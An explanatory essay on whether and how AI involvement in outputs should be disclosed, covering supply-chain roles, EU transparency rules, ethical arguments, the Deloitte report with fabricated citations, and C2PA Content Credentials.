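# Should AI Components Disclose Their Involvement to the People Who Rely on Their Output?

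## What does it mean for an AI component to disclose its involvement?

AI disclosure means telling people that artificial intelligence helped make something they read, hear, run or act on, or that they are dealing with an AI system. Much of the AI people encounter today is an AI component, which is a model or AI feature that a company builds into a larger product or workflow, often after buying it from another company. The end recipient, the person who ultimately reads, runs or acts on the output, may never have chosen to use AI. Nearly every disclosure results from a decision by a company or employee to attach a notice, fill in a list of parts, or program an assistant to introduce itself as an AI, even though people speak loosely of a component "disclosing its involvement".

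### A letter about a roof

A model company runs a large language model on its own servers and sells access to it. A software vendor builds that model into a product for handling insurance claims, with a "draft letter" button that sends the claim file and the policy to the model and returns a draft. An insurer buys the product. After a storm, one of its employees opens a claim for a damaged roof and a water-stained ceiling, presses the button, reads the draft, changes a sentence and approves it. The letter tells the claimant that the policy covers the roof but not the ceiling. The claimant believes it and pays for the ceiling instead of contesting the decision.

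The example is invented, but insurers already work this way. Victor Tangermann's *Allstate Says Almost All Its Communications About Insurance Claims Are Done With AI Now* relays a Wall Street Journal interview in which the American insurer's chief information officer said that OpenAI's GPT models write emails to claimants. "The claim agent still looks at them just to make sure they're accurate," the officer said. Allstate's chief executive gave a similar account at a public event, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025). Allstate objected to the coverage, but Futurism reported that the Journal's correction changed only the number of representatives and the name of a vendor. Insurance Journal's *Teach Insurance Teams to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Clients* (2026), a trade article on staff training, opens with almost the same scene,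 in which a customer asks whether storm damage to a building is covered and an employee has AI draft a reassuring reply.

Each party in the chain knows something different. The model company knows the model's version, how it trained the model and how the model scores on tests. It knows almost nothing about the letter, because it receives only a request from the vendor's account with some text in it. The vendor knows which model it calls, what instructions it adds to the claim file and which documents it gives the model. It may tell the insurer all of this, or only that the product offers "smart drafting". The insurer knows that its staff draft letters with AI and sets the rules for checking them, but it may not know whose model the vendor uses or notice when the vendor switches to another. Only the employee knows how carefully anyone read the draft. By default, the claimant learns nothing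 about the model or the checking, and receives only a letter with the insurer's and employee's names on it.

This kind of layering is also common outside insurance. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reviews public information, as of the end of 2025, on 30 AI agents (systems that take actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, over several steps). Most of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, with other companies' software on top. The paper concludes that no single party in such a chain bears clear responsibility.

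European law names some of these roles. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the vendor is a provider because it develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The insurer is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The employee acts for the insurer and is not a separate deployer. If the insurer retrained the system and put it into service under its own brand, it would also become a provider. The model company supplies a model, not a finished system, and the Commission only encourages such suppliers to build in measures that make the vendor's task easier.

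### Four kinds of disclosure

The word "disclosure" covers at least four practices, which differ in who makes the statement and who receives it.

| Kind | Who makes it | Who receives it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking of an output | The provider (the vendor) | Software, and people who run a detection tool | One output: the text of this letter |
| Visible or audible label | The deployer (the insurer) | The end recipient (the claimant) | Usually one output |
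| Inventory of components | A supplier (the model company or the vendor) | A buyer (the vendor or the insurer) | A system, whatever it produces |
| Statement by an agent that it is an AI | The agent, as its provider designed it | The person in the exchange | The system on the other side of the exchange |

Marking means putting a machine-readable sign in or on an output to show that AI made or altered it. The sign may be a watermark, which is a signal embedded in the content that software can detect, or a signed record, such as the Content Credentials that accompany media files. According to the Commission, marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and a provider need not keep the item's full history. A mark helps a claimant only if someone suspects that AI was involved in the letter and runs a detector on it.

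A label is a notice that a person can see or hear without special tools, such as a line at the foot of the letter saying, "We drafted this letter with AI and a member of staff checked it." The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* assigns marking to providers and labelling to deployers, as the table does. This makes practical sense in the insurance case because the vendor cannot know which drafts the insurer will send or what the insurer's staff did to them. But labels tend to become statements about the organisation in general rather than the particular output. A claimant who reads on the insurer's website that it uses AI "in our services" still doesn't know whether it used AI for this letter. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a sentence is not enough on its own for chatbots and other systems that converse with people.

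An inventory of components goes to a buyer. The best-known form is the SBOM for AI, a list of software components that also covers models and datasets. The insurer could use it to learn which model is in the claims product, but not which letters the model drafted, because the list is the same for every letter the insurer sends, including those an employee typed from scratch. Geraldo Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, raises the same limit for model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish about their models. A model card documents a system but doesn't show what the system did in a given passage.

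The fourth kind of disclosure concerns identity. If the claimant telephoned the insurer and an AI agent answered, the agent could begin by saying that it is an AI. The Commission also wants agents to state on whose behalf they act. The letter comes with no such statement. One part of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with AI, but it covers only direct interaction. The Commission says this duty does not extend to customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate.

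An artist can be human even if AI helped make the music, so the streaming service Spotify labels the two separately. Its "AI Persona" badge tells listeners that the artist on a profile is not human. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the badge "is about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made." Spotify uses separate AI credits for the music, each attached to a contributor's role on a track, such as lyricist or vocalist. A human singer who used an AI-generated backing track could therefore have an AI credit and no badge.

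### Degrees of involvement

An employee might write a letter alone and run a spell-checker over it, write it in English and have a model translate it into Spanish, give a model five bullet points and rework the draft, or have a model generate the letter and approve it unread. If the only labels are "AI" and "no AI", somebody has to decide which of these four letters count as AI.

The Commission exempts standard editing, such as spell-checking, grammar correction and minor polishing, from marking. It requires marking for changes of substance, such as summaries and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. Translation is hard to classify. The Commission's earlier draft, as the law firm Covington summarised it, counted AI translation as a substantive change that required marking, along with turning black-and-white images into colour. The final guidelines of July 2026 list both as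 exempt minor alterations. There is a case for each version, because a translation is supposed to preserve meaning, but a mistranslated exclusion clause would mislead the claimant as much as a badly drafted one.

One answer is to replace the two boxes with a scale. Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating*, propose six levels, loosely modelled on the levels of driving automation:

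- Level 0: no AI at all.
- Level 1: automated refinement such as spell-checking or audio clean-up.
- Level 2: brainstorming, outlines and summaries, with a human writing the final text.
- Level 3: some generated material that is neither the focus of the work nor a change to its core meaning.
- Level 4: a contribution comparable to a human co-author's.
- Level 5: full generation.

Creators rate their own work, and a work with several parts takes the rating of its highest-rated part. A video game with human-written code and human-made models but generated music is rated Level 4. The rule is simple to apply, but it loses most of the information the scale was designed to record, so a player who cares about the code can't tell from the rating how it was made.

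The scale also gives the same rating to an insurance letter that an employee checked line by line against the policy and one that nobody read, because Level 5 includes any document copied whole from a language model, "regardless of subsequent human editing". To the claimant, that difference probably matters more than any other. Xexéo's proposal handles this better by using separate scores. One records how far AI or an editor reworked an existing text, a second how the text was generated (from fully human writing to a multi-step automated pipeline), and a third what review it had, from none to independent validation. The two letters would have the same generation score but different review scores. However, the form takes more work to fill in. Xexéo concedes that extra categories bring inconsistency and fatigue, and that a scheme may look more rigorous than it is if authors cannot tell neighbouring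 levels apart.

That worry has proved justified in practice. Some open-source software projects ask contributors to sort their code into three levels, and *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) quotes two such policies. One project's most human category still allows AI suggestions, while the other project's "human-written" category allows no AI involvement. The second project admits that the border between "assisted" and "generated" is fuzzy and promises not to punish anyone over it. The first draft of the EU code likewise made deployers choose between "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version drops that classification but offers three optional icons, for generated content, modified content and general use.

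Letting people describe their AI use in their own words does not fix the problem either. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) examined the AI-use statements of 160 papers. Most named no model, and some were hard to interpret because they used terms like "data generation", which could mean many things. Listing the roles AI played, as Spotify's credits do, may work better for products that divide neatly into roles, which a song does but a two-paragraph letter does not.

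### Trust, reliance and whether the letter is right

Research on automated advice distinguishes trust in a system from reliance on its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical studies, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting advice. A claimant who dislikes the insurer's use of AI but pays for the ceiling anyway has relied on the letter. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning.

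Calibrated reliance, which many researchers call appropriate reliance, means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. The related idea of calibrated trust comes from older work on industrial automation, whose designers wanted to help operators decide when to depend on a machine. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The paper also notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and calibrated reliance in largely the same way, so an experiment on "calibrated trust" may have counted how often people followed advice.

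Suppose the insurer sends 100 AI-drafted letters and 95 are correct. Claimants who accept every letter will be right 95 times without having distinguished the good letters from the bad. Printing "drafted with AI" on all 100 doesn't help them do so, because the notice is the same on every letter. It can only make claimants more or less wary of the whole batch. If it led half of them, effectively at random, to contest their letters, they would challenge about 47 correct letters to catch two or three wrong ones. That could still be worthwhile if contesting takes one phone call and a wrong letter costs thousands, but claimants' trust would still not be calibrated, since it would not depend on whether their letter was correct. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions put to language models, warns that lowering trust may drive people to avoid a system altogether without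 improving their decisions about when to rely on it.

When only some letters bear the label, it does give readers information about those letters on average. Goumiri and colleagues base their case on this, arguing that generative models make distinctive kinds of errors, so a reader who knows the level of AI involvement can apply the right amount of scrutiny. The argument holds only if risk rises with that level, which their paper asserts but does not measure. If 3% of AI-drafted letters were wrong, compared with 6% of letters that staff wrote unaided, a claimant who became more suspicious on seeing the label would be adjusting in the wrong direction.

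Xexéo argues that how someone produced a text, whatever kind of text it is, does not by itself establish how reliable it is. People leave errors unchecked in their own prose, reviewers sometimes check generated prose carefully, and a text with a complete production log can still be false. The claimant needs to find out whether the policy excludes the ceiling. The wording of the exclusion bears directly on that question, as does a second reading by somebody who knows the policy. Knowing that a model wrote the first draft gives the claimant at most a reason to check the answer.

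## Why might people be owed this information, and why might they not?

An insurer might have a duty to tell a claimant that AI drafted the letter, even if knowing this would not help with the ceiling claim. Similarly, a patient can reasonably ask which surgeon will operate, even at a hospital where every surgeon is equally good. Some of the most careful arguments about such duties come from medical ethics and scholarly publishing, and not all of them apply to an insurance letter.

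### Choice and trust

Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, defends disclosure as a matter of respect for people's own choices. The essay concerns chatbots that pass for human, and its argument runs as follows:

1. A choice is fully a person's own only if the person has no false beliefs about the facts relevant to it.
2. When nobody mentions the chatbot, people reasonably assume they are talking to a human.
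3. Whether they are talking to a human is relevant to what they choose to do.
4. So a company that hides the chatbot makes its users' choices less their own.

Most of the dispute is over step 3, and Marchegiani offers two tests of relevance. Under the intention test, a false belief undermines a choice if it leads people to do something other than what they intended. Someone who boards the Cambridge train believing it goes to Oxford has made such a mistake, but someone going to Oxford who wrongly thinks the train continues to Manchester still gets where they meant to go. The materiality test, borrowed from a British court ruling on medical consent, asks whether a reasonable person in that position would take the fact into account. Marchegiani argues that mistaking a chatbot for a human is relevant under both tests, because users are polite to spare feelings that the software doesn't have,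 and share personal details as they would with a human.

The claimant with the damaged roof wants to avoid paying for repairs that the insurer should cover. A false statement about the policy defeats that aim, but a false belief that an employee typed the first draft is more like the mistake about Manchester. The materiality test is easier to meet, because a reasonable claimant might well consider how the insurer produced the letter when deciding whether to contest it.

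Surveys suggest that many people would want to know when AI is used in their care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites polls in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be told about its use. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that patients' preferences cannot settle what doctors must reveal. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but doctors would still have no duty to reveal their sexuality. The example shows that a poll is not enough to establish a duty, but the comparison with AI is limited because a diagnostic tool's weaknesses may affect whether the diagnosis is right, and a doctor's sexuality does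 not.

Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, bases the case for disclosure on those weaknesses, which include bias and a mismatch between a system's assumptions and a particular patient's situation. A doctor who keeps quiet about them may undermine the patient's consent or fail in a duty to warn. Hatherley answers that hospitals should fix, restrict or stop using a tool with such weaknesses instead of asking patients to accept the risk. Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may take secrecy as disrespectful or paternalistic, which is a reason to tell them that does not depend on risk.

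In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technologies at the University of Hamburg, argues that people should, with few exceptions, trust only what deserves trust, and that a false belief about where something came from makes them worse at judging whether it does. Hiding AI's involvement therefore leads people to misplace their trust, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them, and telling them about it removes the false belief.

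The argument is strongest where AI changes what kind of thing the person is looking at. One of Simon's examples is AI built into an email program's search. People searching their mail expect to find existing messages, but a generative feature may write new text in response. A user who doesn't know this could mistake the new text for a real message. The insurance letter is a real letter whether a person or an AI drafted it, so disclosing the AI's role corrects a smaller mistake.

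Sahebi and Montefiore (2026) make a similar distinction in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*. They describe a colleague who silently tidies meeting notes with ChatGPT as deceiving people in a trivial way that is objectionable but arguably permissible. A friend who reads out an AI-written eulogy does something more serious, because mourners take the words as a sign of the friend's feelings. A claimant may take a claims letter as a sign that someone considered the claim, though not as a sign of the employee's feelings. If the employee approved the draft without reading it, the claimant's belief is false.

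### Responsibility and the public record

People harmed by an AI system may need to know whose work contributed to the harm before they can get anyone to put it right. Suppliers' contributions are often hidden, so companies should disclose them. This argument can draw on *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which describes AI supply chains that often have little documentation of who depends on whom. The paper examines how such arrangements help or block efforts to stop, correct, compensate for and prevent harm.

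According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), employers use hiring systems assembled from different vendors' résumé parsers, ranking algorithms and scoring models, and rely on the vendors' assurances that these parts are neutral. A rejected applicant who reads "we use AI in recruitment" still can't tell whose parser misread the résumé. Suppliers also can't disclose risks they don't know about. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' parts interact.

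The claimant can complain to the insurer without knowing anything about the supply chain behind it. The insurer needs the vendor's name, and the vendor needs the model's version number. So the argument from responsibility is a stronger argument for inventories for buyers, regulators and courts than for a disclosure line at the foot of the letter.

The fourth argument concerns the public as a whole. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said that Europeans have "the right to know" whether AI created or altered what they see, hear or read, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice*. One reason, given in Simon's essay, is that synthetic material now passes for real, and people who cannot tell the difference come to doubt genuine material and honest sources too. The makers of synthetic material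 should therefore mark it, if reliable marks would let people distinguish it.

Much of the benefit of disclosure goes to people who never see the particular item, so a publisher acting alone has little reason to disclose. That is a good argument for a common rule, but the rule has to cover most synthetic material. If only half of all synthetic images are marked, a viewer who finds no mark learns little and may wrongly conclude that the image is genuine.

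### The person who signs

Hatherley's case against disclosure covers tools that inform a doctor's decision without making it. Patients rely on the doctor's judgment, and Hatherley argues that doctors do not owe them a list of everything that shaped it, which might include "vague memories from a medical school lecture" (a phrase from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen). An AI recommendation plays the same part, so on this view doctors have no duty to mention it. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus-group study in health care, a participant asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture.

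Hatherley adds that a duty to disclose could hurt patients, because hospitals and developers could use the notice to deflect blame when a badly chosen tool causes harm. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* makes the related point that asking a patient to consent to a tool the doctor has good reason to think faulty does not make its use acceptable. Someone who favours disclosure can accept this objection to treating disclosure as a substitute for care.

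The comparison with a remembered lecture is weaker, because an AI can write the whole answer and leave the doctor only to sign it. An insurance employee with a long queue can approve an AI's draft without forming any judgment, and the claimant then relies on a human judgment that was never made. EU law reflects this difference by exempting some published AI-generated text from labelling only if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

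Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* describes how UC San Diego Health tells patients when software generated part of a message, and names the clinician who reviewed and edited it. Members of the health system's AI committee had debated whether the notice was necessary, since clinicians already use other shortcuts. The notice respects both sides of the argument by also identifying who is responsible for the message, but it would mislead patients if the named clinician had only clicked "send".

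### Too many labels

In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (3 July 2026), BSA, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council, all technology trade associations, told the European Commission that blanket disclosure causes "information overload" and speeds up habituation, in which people stop noticing what they see often. They argue that attention is limited and that uniform rules use it up by putting many labels on content unlikely to deceive anyone. They conclude that disclosure duties should depend on the actual risk of deception.

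Google and Meta made the same complaint later that month while signing the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling. On 24 July, Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that people will find it harder to get clear context if "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" flood online content. Four days later, Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, wrote of labels and disclosures "overwhelming people" and adding regulatory complexity for providers.

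These companies have money at stake. PPC Land (2026) reports that more than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads by the end of March 2026, and a visible label could make those ads less appealing. None of the three statements cites evidence of habituation, but the worry is still plausible because people do dismiss cookie notices without reading them.

The EU code partly answers this complaint because it requires fewer visible labels than the complaint suggests. PPC Land reports that the code requires them only for deep fakes and for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and that the Commission supplies a common set of icons. People don't notice machine-readable marks unless they look for them.

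A test from medicine could help decide the remaining cases. In Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, disclosure depends on the risk of physical harm, including the chance that an error reaches the patient, and on whether the patient could do anything useful with the information, such as opting out. If financial loss replaces physical harm, a letter refusing to pay for a ceiling would probably require disclosure, because a mistake is expensive and the claimant can contest it, while a spelling correction would not. The trade associations also want selective labelling, but their criterion is whether the content is deceptive. The two criteria can give different results for something like the claims letter, which could cost its reader thousands but doesn't impersonate anyone or fake an event.

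### The same label on everything

*Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should decide for themselves whether to disclose. Some of the group once wanted journals to make disclosure compulsory. They now argue that AI is becoming part of ordinary word processors, that writers can no longer tell which words it affected, and that journals cannot reliably detect undeclared use. A sentence such as "ChatGPT was used to assist writing this manuscript" does not help a reader evaluate a particular claim. They compare AI to the post office, which is indispensable to a study that collects samples by mail but needs no acknowledgement.

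A yes-or-no label for AI involvement usually tells people little if almost everything involves AI. In information theory, such a label carries the most information, one bit, when half of all items involve AI. It carries about 0.29 bits on average when 95% do, and about 0.08 when 99% do. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that some participants already saw no need to disclose, probably because they thought readers should assume AI use anyway.

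Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, reach a related result with an economic model of a content platform where viewers place less value on anything labelled as AI-generated, and punish creators more heavily if the platform catches them hiding it. Detection is imperfect, so some creators hide it anyway. Compulsory disclosure is most profitable for the platform only when the quality of AI content and the savings from using it are both intermediate. If AI content is poor, the rule mainly discourages people from making it. If it is very good, labelling suppresses work that viewers would otherwise have valued, and the platform earns most by giving up enforcement. Creators as a group lose from disclosure even where the platform gains. Because the model deals only with these gains and losses, it can predict when platforms will want labels but cannot establish what they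 owe viewers.

A more specific label avoids much of the problem. If an insurer's staff check only half of its AI drafts, a claimant learns a good deal from a truthful label that reads "nobody checked this draft", even when AI drafts nearly every letter. *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* asks authors to declare all AI use in enough detail to separate their own ideas and drafts from the AI's changes. Hosseini and colleagues reply that this is too much work and that authors will write blanket sentences instead. That is a fair prediction, but their own proposal covers only AI that revises existing text, and they treat AI that generates new text as a different matter.

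### What a record gives away about its author

Disclosure also reveals something about the person who made the item. Hosseini and colleagues worry that if researchers disclose that they used AI to polish their English, a reviewer may guess that they are not native speakers and judge their papers more harshly. On this argument, compulsory disclosure harms people who have done nothing wrong, because some readers will hold what it reveals against them. Sahebi and Montefiore point to research in which people regarded users of generative AI as less competent and less authentic.

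Changing who sees the record, and when, removes some of the danger. Hosseini and colleagues suggest a voluntary checkbox that becomes visible only after a journal has published the paper. The C2PA standard for media files allows a record to state that AI made a picture without naming the person who asked for it. Neither measure protects an author from readers who think less of any work that involved AI.

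### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. It cost A$440,000 and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to research papers that do not exist, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the problem when he saw that the report credited another Sydney academic with a book he didn't recognise. In *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), Rudge recalls concluding that AI had probably made the book up.

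Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law show that it had assessed a business case and agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. It had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte apologised when the errors came to light, but a senior official complained that it had not told the department that AI was the cause.

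The corrected report, published in early October, discloses the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. Deloitte's covering letter says the addition records the tool agreed for the technical work, and mentions no added disclosure about the citations or the court case. By the letter's account, the disclosure covers the AI use that the department had approved but omits the use that caused the errors. NDTV's *Deloitte to repay Australian government after AI errors found in official report* says the new version removed more than a dozen fictitious references. Rudge objected that Deloitte had replaced single false references with several new ones.

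Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department had demanded A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, while an opposing senator wanted all of it refunded. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, but the department had written that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis.

If the original report had carried the disclosure that the corrected one carries now, the department would have learned nothing, because it already knew about the AI that analysed the code. The false citations would have gone out unchanged. A more precise note saying that a language model had completed the footnotes would have been more useful, because officials would have known where to look for errors, but someone would still have had to check the citations.

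Deloitte could have prevented these errors by checking its report, even without disclosing that it had used AI. Disclosure could at most have prompted the check. A library catalogue search would have revealed that the books were imaginary. According to a journalist's enquiry in the released letters, the report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used it to support a point about software design, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Only someone who read the article would have noticed that it didn't support the point.

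This supports Hatherley's view that the main fault in such cases is careless use. It gives less support to the idea that a responsible professional makes the tool irrelevant. Deloitte put its name to the report and took financial responsibility for it, but the false references still reached the public. The objection to disclosure holds only if the professional reads the text carefully as well as being answerable for it.

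Disclosure would have mattered even if every citation had been correct, because the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had considered where it wanted AI used in this project, and Deloitte took part of that decision away by not telling it. Knowing the cause of an error also helps in deciding how much else to recheck, since a mistyped footnote is little reason to doubt the other citations, while a model that invents sources is a reason to doubt them all. The department asked Deloitte to check every reference and citation before sending a corrected report.

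### Which premises can evidence decide?

We can't determine by experiment whether an insurer owes claimants a fact they wouldn't use, or how much unfairness to honest authors is acceptable for the sake of a public record. But each of the eight arguments also depends on at least one empirical claim about how people act or what happens to records.

| Argument | Empirical premise | Finding that would count against it |
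|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Learning of AI involvement would change what a reasonable person does | Well-informed people act the same either way |
| Better-judged reliance | Disclosure helps people tell right output from wrong | It makes them equally wary of both |
| Responsibility | Disclosure helps people trace an error to its source | Investigators still cannot find which part failed |
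| Public record | Marks survive and cover most synthetic material | Most items reach viewers without a mark |
| Responsible human | The person who signs catches the AI's errors | Reviewers approve wrong drafts about as often as right ones |
| Label overload | People notice each label less as labels multiply | Attention holds up as labels become common |
| Ubiquity | AI use is too common for a label to separate items usefully | Specific labels still pick out riskier items |
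| Exposure of authors | Readers treat people worse for disclosing | Readers judge the same work alike with or without the disclosure |

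## How can a file or a text carry a record that AI made it?

Marks can serve the public only if companies can reliably attach them to pictures, recordings and text. A company can attach a signed record to a file, embed a watermark in the content, store a fingerprint of it in a database, or log everything its model produces. Each method requires the company to act when the AI makes the item, or soon afterwards. AI detectors instead examine an unmarked item and estimate whether AI made it. Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, describe signed records as shifting the burden of proof from the people who see content to the people who produce it.

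### Statements, a hash and a signature

Content Credentials are the most developed kind of signed record for media files. The standard behind them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which brought together an Adobe project and a Microsoft and BBC project in 2021. The signed bundle attached to a file is its manifest. Under version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) published in January, software builds a manifest roughly like this:

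1. It writes statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions. They may cover the camera or program, the edits and the place. A list of actions, such as "created" or "cropped", is compulsory.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way of making a second file with the same one. The software leaves out the bytes that hold the manifest, because a manifest cannot contain its own hash.
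3. It hashes each statement too, and lists all these hashes in a short document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.
5. If possible, it gets a time-stamp from an outside service to prove that the signature existed on that date. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.

One signature therefore protects both the picture and its manifest. If someone changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they change that hash to fit, the claim no longer matches it, and if they change the claim too, the signature check fails.

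The public key comes inside a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. Websites prove their identity to browsers in the same way. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts, and products must pass its conformance programme before they can get a certificate from one of them. A forger can still sign a manifest with a home-made certificate. The signature will match the key, but a checking tool will not report the signer as trusted.

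The signer vouches only for its own statements in the manifest, which the claim lists separately from those the software merely gathered, such as a caption typed by a user. The signer also isn't responsible for ordinary metadata elsewhere in the file, such as a GPS position, even when the hash covers it.

### One image, three companies

Suppose a newspaper wants an illustration for a story about storm damage. A designer asks one company's image generator for a tiled roof with a hole in it, then crops and brightens the result in another company's photo editor. The newspaper's publishing system shrinks the picture and puts it online. If all three products support Content Credentials, the manifests would look something like this, with invented hashes:

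| | Generation | Editing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Image generator | Photo editor | Publishing system |
| Actions | Created, by a trained model | Opened, cropped, brightened | Opened, resized, published |
| Hash of the picture | 7f3a… | b91c… | 02de… |
| Predecessor cited | None | Generated picture | Edited picture |
| Manifests in the file | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The standard calls an earlier item an ingredient (C2PA, 2025). An ingredient can be a parent, which the new file directly continues, a component, such as one clip in a longer video, or an input, such as the prompt given to a generator. Here each picture is the parent of the next, and the editor and the publishing system each copy the earlier manifests into the new file and add their own.

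A reader can confirm that the published picture's hash is 02de…, but can't recompute 7f3a… because the original pixels are no longer in the file. In the workaround described by the C2PA explainer, the photo editor checks the generated picture on opening it and records the result in its own manifest. The reader can still verify that the generator signed a statement about an AI-made picture with the hash 7f3a…, but has to rely on the photo editor for the link between that picture and the one in the newspaper.

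If the designer had cropped the picture in a program that ignores Content Credentials, the hash would no longer match it. The next compliant program could still sign the cropped version, and its maker would then implicitly vouch for an unrecorded crop.

### The source-type field

The statement that AI made the picture is a single value in a field called "digital source type". The possible values come from the IPTC (International Press Telecommunications Council), a standards body for the news industry. The value for a fully generated picture is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Other values cover photographs, composites that include AI-generated parts, and images made by a formula without training data, such as fractals. In a manifest, the value is attached to a specific action, so the record can show that a model created the roof and a person cropped it.

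Software can also write this field into a picture's ordinary metadata without C2PA. That requires no certificate, key or conformance test, and it is useful when everyone cooperates, such as when a picture desk sorts images from its regular suppliers. But anyone with a free metadata editor can delete or change the value without leaving a trace. C2PA recommends putting the information inside the manifest, where the signature ties it to the signer.

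Neither version checks whether the content itself looks AI-made. If a generator leaves the field empty, a C2PA checker finds nothing to report, even if the picture is obviously artificial.

### What a valid signature proves

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at creators whose work needs a high level of trust. Eight days later, it confirmed a fault that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found. Someone could use the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture, to get a signature for an image from a camera outside the service.

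PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format and got the camera to sign it through the same mode. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the picture, not a photograph of a screen.

The camera had signed a picture of a pug in a cockpit that it had not taken. The certificate was genuine, nobody had stolen a key, and the picture hadn't changed since the camera signed it. A valid signature shows who vouched for a record and that neither the record nor the file has changed since. Whether the record is true depends on the signer's honesty and on how well its equipment works.

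Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. It told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance", so even photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof. But a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service.

Revoking the certificates should have exposed those pictures, but the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they kept accepting Horshack's pictures unless someone turned the revocation check on. Nikon couldn't fix this because other people maintain the tools. Horshack asked the developers of one of them, c2patool, to make the check automatic. The C2PA standard classifies a skipped revocation check as information to report, not as a failure.

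The record in the roof example is more believable than a claim that a camera took the picture, because an AI company has little reason to sign a false statement that its own model made it. Such a record could still mislead, because someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could make a trivial change to it with an AI tool and get an accurate record of AI editing.

### Names, places and prompts

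The designer of the roof picture can stay anonymous because C2PA removed personal and organisational identity from the core standard, a change described in a C2PA slide deck (2024). People who want credit can add their name with an extension from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, and sign it with a second certificate. According to IPTC (2026), which keeps a list of verified news publishers, such a certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year.

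Other details can still identify a person. A photograph's manifest may include the place and exact time, and a generated picture's manifest may include the prompt. The standard lets a later signer redact statements from earlier manifests if the new manifest records which ones are missing. Nobody may redact the hash that ties a manifest to its content or the list of actions, so a later signer may not remove the statement that AI created the picture.

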